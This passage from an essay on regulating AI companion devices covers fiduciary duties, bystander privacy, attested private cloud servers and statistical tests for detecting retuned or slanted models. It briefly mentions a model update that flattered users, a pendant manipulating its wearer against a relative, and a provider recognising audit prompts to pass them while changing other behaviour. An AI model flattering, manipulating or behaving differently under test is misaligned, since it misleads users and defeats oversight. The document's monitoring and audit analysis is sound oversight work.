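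The law sometimes settles such questions with a common standard. For example, trustees in many American states must follow the prudent investor rule, which defines good management by an accepted theory of how to balance risk and return. There is no comparable theory for personal decisions such as when to call a brother who drinks.

Fiduciaries can also follow instructions instead of deciding what is best. Richards and Hartzog prefer a best-interests standard because people can't understand complex systems well enough to instruct them. Lange, by contrast, gives the user a right to object to a change even if the provider is right about the user's welfare. In Lange's example, a developer believes it is better for people if an assistant pushes back on requests more often, so it changes the assistant to do that. The developer announces the change and expects to lose business from it, but still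 imposes its own view on users who chose something else.

This standard protects wearers from a provider with strong opinions about families. Under it, even a well-meant and fully disclosed June update would need special justification, and Lange would want the provider to consider giving wearers a choice. But the example closely resembles correcting flattery, which loyalty may require. Lange allows changes required by law or for other people's safety, and suggests independent review of when helping users becomes overruling them.

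The objection is therefore strongest against a duty to promote the wearer's good, and much weaker against a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. Even a provider that doesn't know whether the wearer should ring the brother can know that the clinic's payment shouldn't affect the answer. Legislators could start with that narrower duty and let wearers choose between reasonable styles of advice.

### When loyalty works against the bystander

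The wearer's brother isn't the provider's client, so a duty of loyalty doesn't protect him and may make his position worse. If he and the wearer fell out over their mother's house, a perfectly loyal pendant might search months of dinner conversations for evidence that he was unreliable. Hartzog and Richards acknowledge that critics have called data loyalty "overly individualistic".

The provider could treat the brother as a second principal, but it might still make decisions that leave him worse off. Trustees with several beneficiaries may do this, because their duty of impartiality only stops them from favoring one out of self-interest or partiality. It would also be strange for the provider to owe loyalty to everyone who speaks near a pendant, including people on opposite sides of an argument.

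Limiting what loyalty can justify works better. Lawyers serve their clients, but American ethics rules forbid them to obtain evidence by violating other people's legal rights. Similarly, the norms that govern the information a provider holds could limit its loyalty to the wearer. Benthall and Shekman describe the fiduciary duty of confidentiality as a transmission principle, though it typically protects the client. If the duty also protected the brother, his remark at dinner could prompt a suggestion to call him but couldn't be used as evidence against him.

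Article 5 protects third parties better than a duty of loyalty does, because it covers significant harm to "another person". If a pendant manipulated its wearer into abandoning a brother who then came to serious harm, the brother's injury could satisfy the harm requirement. China's rules also give him some direct protection, because Article 8 forbids services from generating content that insults or defames other people or infringes their lawful rights. The ban on fostering dependence helps him only indirectly, through the wearer's relationships.

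The duty of care also creates a privacy problem for bystanders. Lange would require providers to monitor their users as a group for harms that no individual can see, such as a gradual loss of contact with relatives after an update. To detect this, the pendant's provider would have to track how often wearers talk to each person, including the brother. Lange would let a provider choose a design that keeps it from seeing such data, but only if its real reason is to protect privacy and not to avoid learning about the harm.

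## Technical limits on what the provider can see and change

A legal duty helps the wearer only if somebody notices when the provider breaks it. Engineers can make some breaches impossible and others easier to notice. They can build a pendant whose provider never receives the brother's words, or one whose advice the provider can't change without leaving a trace. So far, companies have put much more work into hiding data from themselves than into limiting how they change their models.

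### Recording less and keeping it on the device

The surest way to keep the brother's remark from the provider is not to record it. *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) describes a pen-shaped prototype that the wearer puts behind the ear for a task and takes off afterwards. A single press takes a photo, a longer press lets the wearer ask a question aloud, and a small motor vibrates to show what the device is doing. The prototype locally processes what it captures.

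Six people tried the wearable device for 12 to 30 minutes while studying or working at a whiteboard. They consistently felt that taking it off ended the session, but putting it on didn't clearly start one. They were uncomfortable using it around others, mainly because people could hear them and because of public attitudes toward wearable cameras. They also wanted more unprompted help, which a device that waits for a press can't easily give. The study was very small and asked only wearers, but a clear ending would be useful at a family dinner, where seeing a sibling pocket the device would be a better sign that the session is over than a light.

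A companion that has to listen all the time doesn't need to store much of what it hears. It could hold the last 30 seconds of sound and save them only if the wearer taps a button. Automatic deletion also helps, as long as it covers the notes the software derives from the sound.

Processing speech on the wearer's phone keeps it from the provider altogether. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that this is also easier to verify, because users control their devices and researchers can inspect the hardware and software. Storing data across millions of phones also leaves attackers no central store to break into. But a phone can run only fairly small models, and Apple and Google send harder requests to their data centers. A pendant could use the phone to transcribe speech and store memories, and send a server only the questions that need a larger model.

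None of this limits the provider's ability to retune a companion. Even if the companion runs entirely on a phone, the provider can change its advice through an app update.

### How Apple's servers prove what they run

A server can't give advice about an encrypted sentence that it can't decrypt. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can handle only simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, so the server will need the plain text for the foreseeable future.

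Apple's answer is to let the server see the text and to restrict what the server can do with it. The design depends on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence, checked by the user's device, of which software a remote server is running. A request passes through these steps:

1. **Publication.** Apple puts a measurement of each software release in a public log that it can't alter without detection. A measurement is a short code computed from the software, and changing anything in the software changes the code.
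2. **Startup.** The server runs only software that Apple has signed. A protected chip holds the server's decryption key, so nobody can copy it.
3. **Selection.** The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address, so Apple can't steer a particular person to a particular server.
4. **Checking.** The phone compares each server's attested measurement with the public log and rejects any server that doesn't match.
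5. **Encryption.** The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed the check can read it.
6. **Reply and deletion.** A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple also left out the tools engineers normally use to log in to a server and inspect it, even during an outage. It promised to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days so researchers can examine what it does.

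If the pendant's provider adopted this design and an engineer later added code that copied transcripts, the measurement would change. Phones would stop sending data until the new version appeared in the public log, and its code would then be open to inspection. With an ordinary server, the wearer has to trust the provider's claim that it doesn't keep transcripts.

These servers keep nothing after each reply, but a companion can still remember past conversations if the phone stores them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes this arrangement, in which the phone sends the conversation history with every new request. A pendant's notes about the brother could likewise stay on the wearer's phone and be on the server only for the seconds it takes to answer.

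### Google's and Meta's systems and their known weaknesses

Google and Meta have built similar systems and already use them for tasks close to a companion's. Google's *Private AI Compute* reports that the Recorder app on Pixel phones uses Google's system to summarize transcripts. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes a chat feature that runs on Meta's system.

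| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's attestation | The user's device | An internal Google system | The user's device |
| Where the measurements are | A public log | A ledger that Google publishes | A log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
| What outside researchers can inspect | The software of every release | Reports by auditors; wider inspection planned as of November 2025 | Code, but not models or system prompts |
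| Whom the user has to trust | Apple, which controls the attestation keys | Google as a whole | The chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA, and Meta for what it keeps private |

The weakness of Apple's Private Cloud Compute is that Apple checks its own system. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, points out that Apple in effect owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees against Apple. In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak data. This makes it harder for one company to cheat, but Apple's devices still trust only software Apple has approved, so Apple alone decides what runs.

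Google's system requires more trust. Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed it for the security firm NCC Group, found that the user's phone relies on a key protected by Google's gatekeeper. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still decide to expose their data. They regarded this as unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips. They also found a timing leak that, under certain conditions, might reveal who had sent a request. Google replied that heavy traffic from other users makes this difficult. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases.

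Meta had its system reviewed before launch, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems, 8 of them high-severity. One was that attestation did not guarantee freshness, so a server might have been able to present an old proof as new. Meta fixed most of the problems before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws*. The phone now sends a new random number each time, and the server has to include it in the proof. In a separate review, NCC Group (2025) warned that the system depends on AMD and NVIDIA security features with "imperfect track records".

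Any of these systems would protect the brother better than an ordinary server, because they make it much harder for employees, contractors and intruders to read what he said. He still has to trust the company to be honest, though much less with Apple's and Meta's designs than with only a promise in a privacy policy.

### Private conversations with a companion the provider can retune

Meta lets researchers inspect all the code in its system but keeps the models and system prompts private. For these, it logs only a digest, also called a measurement.

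Suppose the pendant ran on such a system in June. The provider would add its sentence about relatives who drink and log the new prompt's digest. Every phone would find the digest in the log and keep working. All the privacy guarantees would hold, and nobody at the company could read the dinner conversation, but the pendant would still start recommending distance from the brother. An outsider watching the log could learn that the prompt had changed on 9 June, but not what had changed in it.

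Publishing the prompt would close part of this gap, but publishing the weights would help much less. A matching digest proves that a server is running the same weights as yesterday, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. Researchers can't yet tell from a model's weights how often it will suggest calling a brother, so they have to prompt it repeatedly and count.

A companion's advice can change even if its prompt and weights stay the same. A prompt that tells it to start recommending a clinic in December has the same digest in November as in January. The provider can also change other material that reaches the model. Meta's log, for example, has separate entries for a list of trending topics and for the thresholds of certain checks. A log meant to keep a companion's values fixed would have to cover every such input, including the rules for memory and unprompted speech.

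### Ways to limit changes

A wearer has the strongest protection when they download a model's weights and run them on their own computer, because the provider can't access that copy. They would also need to control the app that supplies the model's instructions and determines what is saved to memory, and few people will do all this for a pendant.

Users who have a company run an open model for them lose most of the protection they would get from running it themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 online model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't answer.

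Many companies sell developers access to a model under a fixed version name, which implies that the model will stay the same. Without attestation, developers have to trust the company not to change it. With attestation, a phone could store digests of the weights and prompt that the wearer has accepted, and refuse to connect to a server that runs anything else.

If phones accepted a new prompt only with digital signatures from two employees, one person couldn't change it alone, as someone did with Grok's prompt. This wouldn't stop a company whose managers agreed on the change. Phones could also require the wearer's approval, so that the provider couldn't override the wearer's choice of version.

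A public log of prompts adds protection against secret targeting. If every phone accepts only logged prompts, the provider can't quietly give one household a special version. But the provider could log a single prompt that gives different instructions for different people, using conditions such as "if the user has a relative who drinks". The log is therefore far more useful if people can read the prompts in it.

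A companion could also keep its standing instructions on the wearer's phone, where the wearer could read and edit them. Apple's system takes a similar approach, in which the device builds each request, including the prompt and the choice of model. However, a model trained to favor a sponsor may keep doing so regardless of the wearer's instructions.

Outside auditors can see what the public can't, but existing audits mostly concern security. Apple (2026), for example, commissioned an audit of its controls over the system that prepares its private servers. It covered security, processing integrity and confidentiality for the year to April 2026. To audit values, an auditor would instead need to ask each new release the same questions before wearers get it. Auditors could do this under a duty of secrecy, so a company that wants to keep its prompts private would have little reason to refuse.

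### Detecting a change by asking questions

People outside the company can run a simpler version of that audit by asking the companion the same questions before and after an update and comparing the answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) automates this by sending a standard set of plain-language prompts to many services over time.

The difficulty is that a model varies its wording even when nothing has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. They collect answers to the same prompts from two sources, which can be two companies or one company on two dates. They then measure how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. The distance between the sources is

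D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S(A, A) is the average similarity between two answers from source A, S(B, B) is the same for source B, and S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. If the sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If answers from the same source match at 12% of positions and answers from different sources at 9%, D is 0.06. To judge whether such a distance could be chance, a computer can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and see how often the shuffled piles are as far apart.

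With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, a test by Gao and colleagues typically caught compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. They checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The companies may have had innocent reasons, such as compressing the model to save money, but users had no way of knowing.

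In one experiment, they trained a model further on computer code, then tested it by asking it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. The test still detected the training more than half the time. Further training seems to affect a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training, so a test on Wikipedia paragraphs might reveal that a provider had retrained its pendant on family advice, though not what the advice was.

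Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks sent the one-letter prompt "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. The checks cost about 14 cents a year for each service and, in laboratory tests, could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach disclosed these probabilities.

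Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model from the first words of its replies. They turn the model's randomness down as far as possible and look for prompts on which it is still almost evenly split between two first words. A tiny change in the weights can make the model always pick the same one. An unchanged model that is evenly split will still give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the researchers used five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They watched 53 services for 23 days and found that 8 changed. One company's public records confirmed that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

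These tests can detect a change but don't identify its cause. Developers can use them more easily than wearers can, because a pendant's app doesn't normally let anyone reduce the model's randomness or see its output probabilities.

### Paired questions that reveal a slant

A tester can learn which way a model leans by asking it two questions that differ only in which side they are about. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for American politics by pairing subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asking models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam, and instead offered a more careful criticism of particular doctrines and movements.

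Either answer might look reasonable on its own, so a reader can see the slant only by comparing the two, and a wearer has no reason to ask both questions.

An AI judge compared each pair for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. The researchers turned its ratings into a score on which 100% means the model treats both sides alike. None of the leading models they tested in the first half of 2026 reached 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. The researchers also scored helpfulness to identify models that seemed balanced because they avoided answering. The judge may have its own slant, though the ranking of the models stayed the same with other judges.

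The method also works well for detecting sponsorship. A tester could describe two clinics to the pendant, ask which one the brother should try, then swap the names and ask again. An unbiased pendant would choose by the description, so it would pick each name about half the time. Just under 200 answers would usually be enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference for one name. This test needs no record of the pendant's past behavior, unlike a before-and-after comparison.

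A paired test would not detect a provider that treats everyone equally badly. For example, a pendant that advised users to distance themselves from every relative with any kind of trouble would pass a test that compared its advice about brothers and sisters, or about drinking and gambling.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a consumer group suspects that an update has made the pendant recommend a paying clinic more often. Before the update, the clinic appears in 20% of answers about getting help with drinking. Afterwards, it appears in 30%. The number of answers the group needs from each version is roughly

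n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the earlier rate and p₂ the later one. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the usual standard. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. With the numbers filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The group therefore needs about 290 answers from the old version and 290 from the new one. It should expect the clinic to appear in about 58 of the old answers and 87 of the new ones. Each question should start a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence a later one. The test accounts should have the same stored memories before and after the update.

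Thirty volunteers with test accounts could collect all these answers in an afternoon, but smaller changes take many more answers to detect, about 1,090 per version for a rise from 20% to 25%. Testing many kinds of advice at once also increases the number needed. A group that checked 20 kinds at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the provider had changed nothing. Dividing the 5% level by 20 corrects for this, but detecting a rise from 20% to 30% then takes about 550 answers per version.

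The group also has to start testing before the update, since nobody can question a version that no longer exists. Outsiders rarely know when an update is coming, so they would have to test continuously or persuade the provider to keep old versions available.

### What outside tests miss

Test accounts can miss how a pendant treats real wearers. It might recommend the clinic only to people who have months of stored notes, or only late at night when the wearer sounds upset. Typed questions from new accounts would never trigger that behavior. They also wouldn't show how often the pendant brings up the brother unprompted or what it leaves out.

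Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could also recognize test prompts and answer them consistently while changing everything else. They think the provider's reputation would suffer severely if anyone found out. Testers can make the prompts harder to recognize by rewording them and using ordinary accounts.

Changes that affect only some conversations are hard to detect, even without deception. According to Chauvin and colleagues, technical faults in 2025 made Anthropic's Claude give worse answers, affecting up to 16% of requests to one model. The faults went unnoticed for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with companies that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, because a few odd answers barely change an average.

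However, that method would be poor at detecting retuning. It is designed not to flag differences in default system prompts, which it treats as legitimate, but a wearer would want to know if the system prompt changed. Anyone choosing a test first has to decide which changes it should detect.

Finally, testers find only what they think to measure. OpenAI extensively tested the update that made its model flatter users, but none of the tests measured flattery. Even a clear result needs interpretation. If the pendant less often suggests phoning relatives after an update, testers can't tell from the count whether wearers are better off.

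### The cost of pinning

Pinning a model version protects a wearer from harmful updates but also delays helpful ones. For example, a user who had pinned the version of GPT-4o before the flattering one would have avoided the flattery, but a user who had pinned the flattering version would have kept it after OpenAI withdrew it for everyone else.

Old software also has known security holes, so Meta's system makes its components expire, and phones reject a server that runs expired ones. The basic server software expires after weeks and a model after months. A wearer on such a system couldn't keep the same software and model indefinitely.

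Because Meta releases the components separately, though, a provider could update some and leave others alone. It could replace the operating system every week while keeping the same model and prompt, renewing the log entries for both before they expired. The wearer would then get security fixes without a change in how the companion gives advice. Companions should normally be updated this way.

When the fault lies in the model itself, the provider may be able to fix it only by retraining or replacing the model. This could happen if attackers learn to control an old model through instructions hidden in emails, or if a model encourages a wearer's worst impulses. In such cases the provider needs some power to override a pin (the wearer's choice to keep a particular version of the model). But the provider could abuse that power, because it can present almost any change as a safety measure.

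A reasonable compromise would let wearers pin the model, prompt and memory rules, keeping them unchanged for a fixed period, perhaps six months. The provider could end a pin early only if it published what harm the old version does and how it measured that harm. It should also keep the old version running for auditors, which would cost little compared with serving it to every customer. The auditors could then put 290 questions to each version and check whether the emergency update changed only what the provider said it would.
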